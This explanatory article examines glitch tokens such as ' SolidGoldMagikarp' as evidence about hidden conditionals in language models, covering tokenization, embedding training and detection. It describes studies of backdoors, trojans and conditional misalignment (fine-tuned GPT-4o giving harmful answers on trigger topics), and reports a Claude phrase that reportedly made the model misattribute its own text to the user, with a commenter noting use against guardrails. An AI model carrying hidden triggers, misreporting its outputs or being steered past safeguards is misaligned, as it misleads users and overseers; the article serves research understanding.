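# Glitch tokens as evidence about undetectable hidden conditionals in language models

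## What glitch tokens are, and what a hidden conditional would be

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Glitch tokens are entries in that vocabulary that reliably make a model produce strange output, although nobody designed them to. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the space at the front. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to repeat the string, and it kept answering "distribute" over many attempts.

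The string is a Reddit username. In *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, Watkins and Rumbelow (2023) traced other glitch tokens to members of a Reddit forum who post ever larger integers, to log files from computer games, and to the back end of a shopping site.

Glitch tokens have since become part of an argument about AI safety. Developers judge a model largely by testing it, and tests cover a tiny part of what users may type, so a model that behaves badly on only a few rare inputs could pass. Some people take glitch tokens as evidence that training leaves such behaviour in networks, while others think they are a different, more trivial kind of fault.

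### How a string becomes a token

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps for as many merges as the designer chooses.

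Their toy example has four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot marking the end of each word. Five pairs of adjacent symbols each occur twice, and the algorithm happens to merge r and the dot first, which gives "r·". Next l and o become "lo", then "lo" and w become "low", then e and "r·" become "er·". After these four merges, no pair occurs more than once. The vocabulary can now represent "lower", which is not in the sample, as "low" plus "er·".

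The example also leaves "lo" in the vocabulary, although it no longer occurs on its own in the sample because every "lo" has become part of a "low". Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing with "safeguar", which had always merged into "safeguard" in their training text. They found no such symbols in their test data and pointed out that undoing the merge would fix the problem. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found many such tokens in the vocabularies of later models, including " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username " TheNitromeFan".

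The usual explanation for tokens that are whole usernames is that the tokenizer learns its merges from one body of text and the model trains on another. A string can therefore be common enough in the first to get its own token but almost absent from the second. A token that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data is called under-trained. This term describes the token's history, while "glitch token" describes what the model does with it, so a token can be one without being the other.

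Whether a string glitches also depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which the GPT-3 models share and outside developers have reused. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two independent models with that vocabulary, but it was not among the tokens they confirmed in GPT-2. The wrong word a model gives also varies. A contributor to the Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) found that text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, reliably gave "disperse".

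### From token to prediction

Inside the network, a token is a vector, or list of numbers. The input embedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up a token's row to get its input embedding. The network's layers then work on this vector in turn, each adding its result to a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Some layers also bring in information from earlier tokens in the text.

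The last layer leaves a final vector, h. To choose the next token, the model compares h with a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, again one per token. If uᵢ is the output embedding of token i, the score of that token is the dot product

zᵢ = uᵢ · h

and this score is the token's logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At the setting called temperature zero it simply takes the token with the highest logit.

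Repeating " SolidGoldMagikarp" depends on two vectors. The token's input embedding must carry enough information for later layers to distinguish it from other tokens, and the model's final state must score the token's output embedding above the other 50,256. A fault at either end can produce a wrong word, so the wrong word alone does not show where the fault is.

Some models use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, a design known as tied embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) lists GPT-2 and Gemma among the models that tie them, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 among those that keep them separate. Qwen3 models tie them at sizes up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upwards. The choice affects glitch tokens because every training step adjusts all the output embeddings, while a separate input embedding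 receives a learning signal only when its token appears in the text.

### Hidden conditionals

In programming, a conditional is an instruction of the form "if this, then that". A hidden conditional in a language model is a distinct behaviour that the model shows only on rare inputs and that its examiners do not know about. The trigger is the input, or the feature of the input, that sets off the behaviour.

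The definition doesn't specify how a hidden conditional originates. In a planted backdoor, someone adds the trigger and the behaviour on purpose. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme concerned with such backdoors. It also reports "natural" trojans, which arise when a network learns a false shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

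Language models can acquire conditionals in a similarly indirect way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it general questions and counted the misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones. A remark about being bored on a road trip produced none, but when the trip was a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers had chosen the poisoned recipes, but no recipe trained the model to give bad answers to a bored traveller. The conditional would have been hidden from an examiner who had only the finished model and the usual questions, though not from the researchers, who knew where to look.

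In this case the network learned a pattern from training data that paired fish with harm, and it learned the pattern well enough that the effect spread from recipes to fishing trips. TrojAI's evaluators also controlled when the trigger worked. In some of their image classifiers, a coloured polygon changed the classification only when it appeared on one chosen class of object. They did this by also training on correctly labelled pictures of other classes with the polygon on them. In such a case it makes sense to speak of a dedicated mechanism, meaning a part of the network's computation that detects the trigger and switches the behaviour.

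A network can also behave oddly on a rare input without a hidden conditional, because it returns logits for every vector it receives, including vectors that training never adjusted it to handle. In software, a program that unlocks when someone types a secret password contains code that checks for that password. A program that reads uninitialized memory may also do the same thing every time, even though nobody wrote code to produce that result. Since both programs can behave consistently, ChatGPT's repeated answer of "distribute" doesn't show whether a hidden conditional produced it.

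The literature on unplanned triggers does not always make this distinction. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) describes trojans that are clearly learned, which can arise in normal training on benign data when a strong pattern goes with a single label. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural backdoors are widespread in clean models, and that defences built against injected backdoors are largely ineffective against them. Its evidence includes triggers that the researchers constructed for untampered models. A constructed trigger proves that the network has a weak spot, but does not by itself show that the network learned to recognise that pattern.

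### Four senses of "undetectable"

Much of the disagreement about glitch tokens turns on the word "undetectable", which people use in at least four senses.

(a) Nobody has noticed the behaviour. This depends on how hard people have looked, and it can change suddenly. Four years after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins published a failure they described as previously undocumented. Elhage and colleagues say that the makers and users of large models routinely discover behaviours they did not know about, even years after training.

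(b) Tests on ordinary inputs do not reveal it. If triggers make up a fraction p of the inputs from which testers draw, n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, and testers need about three million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure computer code and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned even with 20% insecure code. A tester is more likely to find a short trigger by enumerating inputs than by sampling them. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257 single-token triggers, few enough to try one by one, but about 2.5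 billion pairs and 127 trillion triples.

(c) An interpretability summary, meaning a simplified account of a model's internals such as a list of features, a circuit or a description in words, leaves it out although the weights contain it. The simplest model that Elhage and colleagues analyse has no layers. It multiplies two embedding matrices to produce a table with a score for every pair of tokens. They describe the best such table as an approximation to how often one token follows another in the training text. This is an excellent summary for common tokens, but a token that never occurred in training has no such frequencies. The description therefore gives no information about that token's scores, even though the table contains them.

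(d) No efficient test could find it. This claim covers every test that runs in a feasible amount of time, including tests nobody has invented yet, so only a mathematical proof can establish it. The claim is stronger if the tester has the weights than if the tester can only send inputs and read the replies. Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, but that covers only methods people have tried, so it doesn't establish (d).

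### The two arguments

The case for treating glitch tokens as evidence of hidden conditionals runs as follows.

F1. Training produced distinct behaviour on certain rare inputs in widely used language models.

F2. Nobody intended this behaviour, and the developers did not know of it when they released the models.

The training that determines how a model handles odd vocabulary entries uses data that nobody has read in full, and it also determines what the model does with rare phrases, formats and combinations of topics.

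F4. So training may have produced other behaviour on rare inputs that nobody intended and nobody knows of.

F5. Some of that behaviour may be dangerous.

Critics do not usually dispute that the glitches are real. Their argument is about what kind of thing a glitch is.

A1. The behaviour has no aim. A wrong word, an evasion or a random insult serves no purpose and adds up to no plan.

Glitch token behavior reflects a lack of training on those tokens, not learned structure. Rumbelow and Watkins tentatively suggested that the tokens had played very little part in training.

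Researchers can find glitch tokens through weight inspection, which means examining the model's stored numbers without running it on the input in question. Land and Bartolo's method picks out candidates from the embeddings.

A4. So glitch tokens are no evidence for purposeful, learned conditionals that escape inspection.

Both sides can accept F1 and F2. F3 and A2 conflict most sharply, because if the glitches come from an absence of learning, it is unclear what they imply about behaviour that a model did learn. A1 is mainly relevant to F5, although an aimless output can still do damage if other software acts on it. A3 is a reply to a claim that is not explicit in the first argument. F1 to F5 require a behaviour to be undetectable only in senses (a) and (b), and such a behaviour can still be easy to find for anyone who thinks to inspect the right weights.

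## What was observed in models in use, 2023 to 2026

### The discovery

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens while developing a way to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) dates the work to January 2023, at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The method starts with some input and adjusts it in small steps that raise the probability of the chosen word. Tokens are separate items and cannot change by small amounts, so the researchers adjusted embeddings instead, and kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

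The method depends on related tokens having similar embeddings. The researchers studied this with k-means clustering, which sorts embeddings into groups around central points called centroids. Many groups made sense. To see what a group had in common, the researchers looked up the token nearest to its centroid, and kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings rarely belonged to the group whose centroid they were nearest to.

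In GPT-J, many of these tokens lie close to the centroid of the whole vocabulary. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is about 0.06 from it, while the average token is about 1.00 away. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed this after first guessing, wrongly, that the tokens had the shortest embeddings. They learned little about the strings from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them and found that it couldn't repeat them.

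The tokens therefore stood out in the weights of public models before anyone saw the behaviour. The behaviour then appeared in ChatGPT and GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had not released. Both shared a vocabulary with GPT-2 that had been public for about four years, so anyone could have tested its entries on a model one by one. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Rumbelow and Watkins posted their discovery, linked to an earlier exploration of GPT-2's embedding weights, so the pair were not the first to study them.

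The discovery was also partly luck, since Rumbelow and Watkins might never have noticed anything odd if they had clustered only the embeddings of GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model. There they found the opposite pattern. Glitch tokens such as " TheNitrome" are about 3.3 from the centroid, compared with an average of 1.84, and the tokens nearest the centroid are ordinary ones such as " It" and " That". In GPT2-small, glitch tokens appear at both extremes, with " TheNitrome" among the nearest tokens and "inventoryQuantity", another listed glitch token, among the farthest.

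### Searching the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins then looked for every token of this kind. ChatGPT was changing daily and gave users no control over temperature, so they used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, at temperature zero. They asked it to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and a program compared each reply with the token, ignoring quotation marks and capital letters. This cleared all but a few thousand tokens. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asking it to repeat each list as accurately as it could, and ended up with 374 problem tokens.

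They classed about 133 of these as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused tokens are often pieces of familiar words and seldom stand alone. ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ignty" as "sovereignty". It could easily produce these strings within longer ones, but strongly resisted producing them alone. The weird tokens made ChatGPT stall or give an unrelated word, or made davinci-instruct-beta give an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply. The researchers admitted that their working definition was fuzzy and that tokens seemed anomalous to different degrees.

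The 133 weird tokens make up 0.26% of the vocabulary, but this is not a reliable count for either model. A token stayed on the list only if it caused trouble in both stages, so the search would have dropped one that affected only davinci-instruct-beta or only ChatGPT. Rumbelow and Watkins soon extended the list to 141 and called it a starting point. A reader who ran a similar test on text-curie-001, another GPT-3 model, found one more, "herical". A user's chance of running into a glitch token is much lower than 0.26%, because people rarely type strings like "BuyableInstoreAndOnline".

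The behaviour of a commercial chatbot can also change while people are studying it. When the researchers first tried " Smartstocks", ChatGPT reliably repeated it as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it gave "406", and by the time they published, on 5 February 2023, it stalled after the opening quotation mark. On 14 February they added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct still behaved very strangely in OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models.

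If that was a deliberate fix, it took nine days at most. Finding the triggers had been the hard part. The fix seems to have covered only the product that had attracted attention, since people could still get strange replies from a related model on the same company's website.

### A test with controls

GPT-2 and GPT-J were not trained to follow instructions, so their failure to repeat a string on request proves little. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore gave them a pattern to continue. Each prompt had three lines showing a string followed by an exact copy, then a fourth line with the test string and a blank for the copy. The three examples were a capitalised word, a lower-case word with a space in front, and a number. They tested 85 glitch tokens, 100 randomly chosen English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

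| Model | Glitch tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The nonsense strings are the most useful control. A random string of letters and digits is at least as unfamiliar as a Reddit username, but all three models usually copied it, probably because the tokenizer cuts such a string into short pieces that are common in other text. The models could therefore copy strings that were not in their training data, and the failures came from particular vocabulary entries.

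Greater size did not remove the problem. GPT-J is much bigger than GPT2-xl and made no mistakes on the controls, but it repeated far fewer of the glitch tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat. The scores fit this idea, since GPT2-xl scored best and is the only one of the three models whose glitch tokens lie far from the centroid. But three models that also differ in size and training are too few to test it.

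Even the weakest performer repeated a fifth of the tokens. Whether a token glitches therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a test with only one wording could misclassify a token in either direction. The gap between the glitch tokens and both controls is still far too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence for the first premise of the argument about hidden conditionals, that training left distinct behaviour on certain rare inputs in widely used models.

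### Later models

OpenAI built a new vocabulary for GPT-4, and it also had glitch tokens. One in 2023 was " davidjl", a username fragment already on the original list. Several later LessWrong posts that link to Rumbelow and Watkins report searches of newer models. Two from April and May 2023 cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one from January 2025 covers DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

Some writers have used odd tokens to learn about the models. A post of 9 February 2023 used them to work out which underlying models OpenAI's instruction-following versions came from. In September 2025 Lennart Finke published "What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data", about models whose weights OpenAI had released. A vocabulary entry can be a clue because it shows that a string was common in some text the company had collected.

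These reports show that the problem affects more than one vocabulary and more than one company. The 2023 discovery is better evidence that widely used models can have a fault nobody has thought to look for. After February 2023, anyone building a language model could have read about glitch tokens and checked for them, so the later cases may show only that developers didn't think the check was worthwhile.

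We cannot infer from reports like these how common such behaviour is, because people publish the tokens that trigger it and seldom mention the models in which they found nothing. A lack of reports about a model may also mean only that few people have tested it. Even a complete search of a vocabulary covers only single tokens, a tiny part of all rare inputs.

These failures also reveal little about their causes. In the original search, "ignty" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the same test, although one is a fragment of a common word and the other is a username. The test alone cannot even show that the behaviour was unplanned. One person whose username is on the list suggested in a comment that an early model might have produced defamatory text about them, and that the developers might then have filtered their name out of the training data. This was a guess, and it would explain only a few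 of the tokens. But a user who sees ChatGPT stall on a name cannot tell whether the cause is deliberate filtering or an accident.

### The Opus 5 phrase

A more recent case involves no unusual tokens. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post from July 2026, reports that when its author sent Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the words "see the below" followed by a dash, the replies read like messages from a user. The author at first thought Claude was revealing other people's prompts. When asked why it had written the text, Claude consistently claimed that the text had come from the author's own message.

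The author came to think that Claude was behaving like a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to be an assistant and only continues the text it receives. The phrase refers to material below it that isn't there, and a model that continues text would supply it. Variations on the phrase fit this account. "See the math proof below" led to proofs, though not very good ones, and "see the story below" led to stories. The author also got the effect with an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

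Lack of training on the tokens cannot explain this, because "see", "the" and "below" are very common words. The phrase is not a glitch token, but it does seem to be a rare input that triggers unplanned behaviour. It is closer to a hidden conditional than " SolidGoldMagikarp" is, in that the replies draw on things the model learned well. Even so, the network may not contain a dedicated mechanism for recognising the phrase. The general tendency to continue text, which all such models acquire early in training, may be stronger than the assistant training when a message is this short and incomplete.

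Other people reproduced it with mixed success. One reader failed at first, changed the form of the dash, and then got the effect about 70% of the time with Claude's reasoning set to low or medium. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but succeeded through Anthropic's API with Opus 5 and with Fable, another Claude model. A third found that it worked almost every time with reasoning switched off. Someone else compared accounts on the same subscription tier and concluded that some could not show the behaviour, probably because of how the service routed their requests. One reader reported that it had stopped working on the website.

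These differences affect how much a tester can learn by repeating a phrase. If a trigger works 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, two attempts will both fail 9% of the time. But if the account or the settings decide whether the trigger can work at all, the attempts are not independent, and a tester with the wrong account or settings can repeat the right phrase 30 times without seeing it work. It is also unclear from these differences how much of the behaviour comes from the network and how much from the software around it, such as the hidden instructions that a website adds to a conversation.

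The commenters disagreed about what the replies contained. One found mostly mental illness, excessive flattery and attempts to get around safety rules, and inferred that Claude was drawing on a safety-related stage of its training. Another also saw more safety-related text than average, but thought people were more likely to post such replies than, say, recipes. The first replied that they had almost always used the wording "see the transcript below", which might have skewed their results. Settling the question would require running one fixed prompt many times and counting every reply. A few striking examples cannot settle it, and most of what people know about strange behaviour in commercial models comes from such examples.

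Another commenter warned that people could use the phrase to make Claude act against its guardrails.

### Hindsight

The *voting results for the 2023 review*, in which LessWrong's members ranked the best posts of that year, put Rumbelow and Watkins's original post in 19th place. A review later added under the post makes the most direct case that it has a lesson for AI safety. The reviewer accepts the usual explanation of the glitches, but thinks that finding the strange replies unsurprising once you know it "smacks of hindsight bias". The reviewer then asks what else might look bizarre in advance and unsurprising afterwards.

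The history supports the reviewer on this point. Anyone who knew of the leftover entries that Sennrich and colleagues had noticed, and who read through GPT-2's vocabulary, could have predicted that some tokens would cause trouble. Yet Rumbelow and Watkins knew of no earlier report of the failure. An explanation that seems obvious now is therefore poor evidence that experts would have foreseen the problem or can foresee the next one.

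The reviewer also notes that people who see an unfamiliar written symbol do not usually respond by spelling out a sentence of despair in capitals, as GPT-3 once did. The reviewer concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because a person can break the symbol down into lines and dots, while a model receives a token as a single unit. Even so, the comparison shows how poorly human behaviour predicts what a model will do with unfamiliar input.

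It is harder to say which other surprises the episode should lead us to expect. The reviewer compares glitch tokens to mesa-optimizers, which are hypothetical learned parts of a network that pursue goals of their own, and points out that glitch tokens would once have sounded like science fiction too. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects an idea merely because it sounds strange, but it is not evidence that mesa-optimizers exist. Finding one unexpected fault with a simple cause makes it more likely that there are others of the same kind, but a network that pursues a hidden goal would be a very different discovery.

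A commenter under the same post suspected "uninteresting, and perhaps even well-understood effects", and passed on a colleague's suggestion that the cause was hubness. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) defines hubness as the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others, which is common in data with many dimensions. The colleague's example came from music retrieval, where researchers had struggled to understand why their system returned a Joni Mitchell recording so often. The colleague added that if hubness is the cause, the effect is not unique to language models.

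Hubness fits Rumbelow and Watkins's first observation, that the same few tokens turned up next to one centroid after another. It is much less convincing as an explanation of why a model cannot repeat a token. Nielsen and colleagues point out that a language model compares its representations only by comparing the context with the output embeddings. It never computes the distances that Rumbelow and Watkins analysed, between token embeddings or from an embedding to a centroid. Nielsen and colleagues also report that the hubs in a model's predictions are frequent tokens, whereas it was hard to get ChatGPT to produce the glitch tokens at all. Hubness also has trouble explaining GPT2-xl's failure to repeat about half of its glitch tokens, because they tend to lie far from the centroid.

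The commenter may still have been right to suspect a dull cause, but that would not answer the reviewer, who accepts that the cause is simple and asks whether anyone would have found the problem in advance. Understanding an effect reassures someone deciding whether a model is safe to release only if it leads to a list of inputs to check. Researchers had been writing about hubness since at least 2010, but their work did not lead anyone to publish such a list for GPT-2 before Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens by accident.

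## Why the tokens misbehave: what training does to a token it never sees

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the next token in some real text more probable. A token that never occurs in the text is always one of the wrong answers, so its output embedding still changes at every step. If the model stores the token's input embedding separately, the text provides no signal for training it. Much of the behaviour of glitch tokens follows from this difference.

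### The output embedding

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For a single prediction the loss is L = −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token t. It is zero when the model was certain of the right answer and grows as pₜ falls. From the formula for the probabilities, the loss changes with the logit of token i at the rate

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Since zᵢ = uᵢ · h, the gradient on the output embedding, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

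∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Each training step moves every embedding a short way against its gradient. With a learning rate η, which sets the step size, the correct token's embedding moves by η(1 − pₜ)h, towards the final state h, while a wrong token's embedding moves by −ηpᵢh, away from it.

A small example has three tokens and a final state h = (2, 1). The correct token, A, has the output embedding (1, 0). Token B has (0, 1), and token X, which never occurs in the text, has (0.5, 0). The logits are 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves X to about (0.458, −0.021), and its logit for this h drops from 1 to 0.89. B moves by the same amount, but it also moves back towards the final state in contexts where it is the correct token. X never moves back because it is never the correct token.

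Training pushes every unused token along the same h, so unused tokens become similar to one another. Suppose two of them start at (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, is −0.89. If the pushes add up to (−4, −2) for each, the tokens end at (−3.7, −2.1) and (−4.2, −1.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Land and Bartolo describe the shared direction as a constant that the model learns, which lets it give very negative logits to tokens that are never correct.

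The push weakens as the token becomes less probable, because it is proportional to pᵢ. An unused token with a probability of 0.001 gets a hundredth of the push of one with a probability of 0.1, so the more probable token's probability falls faster and catches up. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because most optimisers rescale the gradients. Some models, including GPT-J, also add a number called a bias to each logit. Lowering the bias can help make a token improbable, so the embedding doesn't have to move as far.

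### The input embedding

A model looks up only the rows of tokens that occur in its text. The loss doesn't depend on the row of an absent token, so the gradient there is zero and the row keeps the random values it had before training. The exception is weight decay, a common technique that multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If each step removes a fraction of 0.00001, then after 300,000 steps the row has shrunk to

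(1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

or about 5% of its original length. At a tenth of that rate it would keep about 74%.

Land and Bartolo found that the outcome depends on how developers apply weight decay. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had no weight decay, and its untrained input embeddings were not near zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to them, and they were near zero. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two related open models, decay only the weights used in a given step, and their under-trained tokens have short embeddings whose lengths are still well above zero. So a setting unrelated to a token's meaning determines where its input embedding ends up, as one would expect if the model had learned nothing about the token from the text.

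An embedding can be short even if weight decay never shrank it. Finke's *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 tokens with very short embeddings in OpenAI's released models and gives weight decay as the likely reason. One reader objected that developers normally exempt embeddings from weight decay. The tokens could be untrained even without weight decay, because embeddings usually start short, and one that gets no training signal stays short while the others grow.

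Decay shortens a vector without changing its direction, and most models rescale vectors before each layer processes them. The later layers therefore still receive a direction, though it comes from a random number generator. Their response depends on how that direction lines up with the ones that carry meaning. The response can be the same every time, as it was with ChatGPT and "distribute", even if no part of the network has learned to recognise the token.

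The output can also be unstable. When a user asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " guiActiveUn" at temperature zero, it replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana". This was probably because two tokens had almost equal logits and tiny rounding differences in the hardware decided between them.

A model can process a token often as input and still be practically unable to output it. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a token that marks the start of a text. Land and Bartolo found clear signs in the embeddings that this token had been present in training, yet the highest probability the model gave it in their tests was about 10⁻⁸. The model reads such a marker constantly but never has to predict it. A model's inability to produce a token therefore does not by itself show that the token rarely appeared in training.

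### When one matrix does both jobs

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to read input tokens and to score possible next tokens. According to a detailed comment under the post that announced the glitch tokens, this explains much of what the discoverers saw. An unused token never appears as input during training, so training adjusts its row of the matrix only to make the token less probable as an output. When a user types the token, the network receives that row as input, which the later layers were never trained to handle.

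The commenter believed that GPT-3 kept its matrices separate, and concluded that the clusters in GPT-2's embeddings were a product of tying that would not carry over. Another reader pointed out that this could be checked in GPT-J, which has GPT-2's vocabulary but separate matrices. Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens close to the centroid in both GPT-J and GPT2-small, which contradicts part of the argument, because tying cannot be the only reason for that closeness. GPT-J's untouched input embeddings would be near zero, and so would the centroid if the other embeddings are scattered fairly evenly around zero.

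In GPT-2, the same closeness must have a different cause. The gradient account predicts that unused tokens will share a direction, but it doesn't predict whether they will end up near the middle of the other tokens or far from them. It is therefore consistent with the contrast between GPT2-small and GPT2-xl but doesn't explain it. The account may explain why the discoverers' first guess, about the shortest embeddings, was wrong. They were working in a 768-dimensional space, the size of GPT2-small's embeddings, and in a tied model the scoring side keeps moving unused rows instead of leaving them to shrink.

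Even when embeddings are tied, the model uses them slightly differently at input and output. GPT-2 rescales each coordinate of the final state before comparing it with the rows, which amounts to scoring with a stretched copy of the matrix. The commenter plotted the length of each row against the length of its stretched copy. The two lengths agreed closely for most tokens, but some rare tokens were far from this pattern. So the rescaling affects the rows of those rare tokens differently, although the plot doesn't show how much of the strange behaviour comes from this difference.

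### Leftover fragments and odd strings

A tokenizer creates a token only if the string is common in its sample at that moment, so a token's absence from the training data needs explaining. The merging procedure explains the absence of fragments. GPT-2's token numbers roughly record the order in which the tokenizer made its merges. Lao Mein (2024), in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, compared these numbers with token counts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data.

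| Token | Number in the vocabulary | Count in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24,068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |
| "ertodd" | 36,481 | 125 |
| " petertodd" | 37,444 | 29 |
| "Nitrome" | 42,066 | 8 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42,089 | 0 |
| " TheNitromeFan" | 42,090 | 0 |
| "GoldMagikarp" | 42,202 | 0 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 43,453 | 0 |

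The tokenizer made " TheNitrome" and used it in the next merge to make " TheNitromeFan", so the fragment hardly ever appeared on its own. "Nitrome" is a games developer, which would explain why it entered the vocabulary a little earlier and still occurs eight times.

The fragment " practition" lasted longer. It was useful as the shared beginning of two words until the tokenizer made a token for each of them, which left it almost nothing to represent. The 13 remaining cases are mostly misspellings, the rare form "practitioning", and words broken across lines. One is "practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" and "err". Lao Mein was puzzled that it didn't use the longer " practitioner" and a final "r". It didn't because a tokenizer applies its merges in the order it learned them, and it learned "err", at number 8,056, long before " practitioner".

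The gap of 1,251 places between "GoldMagikarp" and " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a similar cause. Usernames on Reddit often follow "u/" with no space, and GPT-2's tokenizer splits "u/SolidGoldMagikarp" into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp". The gap would arise if the name was less common after a space than in all positions together. Lao Mein suggests instead that the longer token was added only after the tokenizer had processed more of this user's posts, but byte-pair encoding counts pairs over its whole sample at once.

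Whole strings such as usernames usually become tokens because they are repeated extremely often in one place. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, connects that token with a Reddit user who had made 163,477 posts in the counting forum. GPT-2's vocabulary also has several tokens made only of alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters. In *Lao Mein's Shortform*, a reader attributed these to software repeatedly saving text in one character encoding and reading it in another, which roughly doubles the length of the garbled text each round. One page on archive.org has a run of 196,609 characters, exactly the length a single curly apostrophe would reach after 18 rounds.

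A single document can be enough to create an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model with published tokenizer data, to their origin. One file repeated a string of mock Latin to illustrate long variable names in Java. Another listed answers to a Wordle game by dialect and produced tokens about Swiss German.

This would matter little if the model trained on the same text used to build its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo's results allow a rough comparison, because developers often reuse existing vocabularies. GPT-NeoX and Pythia share a vocabulary built from the dataset they trained on. Among the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model, Land and Bartolo confirmed 10 as under-trained in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which reuses this vocabulary with different training data. OLMo and the Pythia model are about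 the same size, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. Similarly, they confirmed 67 tokens in the largest GPT-2 and 200 in GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary with different training data.

" SolidGoldMagikarp" itself fits this pattern less neatly than it seems to. Land and Bartolo confirmed it in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, though GPT-2 probably saw little of it either, since the string doesn't occur in OpenWebText. Their standard for confirmation was strict enough that it could miss a poorly trained token. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and they confirmed a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all three of their prompts. One of those prompts shows the string and its copy 19 times before asking for another copy, which could help a model give even a poorly trained token a higher probability.

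### Tokens that can never be the top choice

Geometry alone might prevent a model from ever ranking some tokens first, whatever the prompt. This happens when a token's output embedding lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output embeddings. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins.

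The proof is short. A point in the hull is a weighted average of the other points, so we can write

u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Taking the dot product of both sides with the final state h gives

z₀ = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ ≤ max(z₁, …, zₙ)

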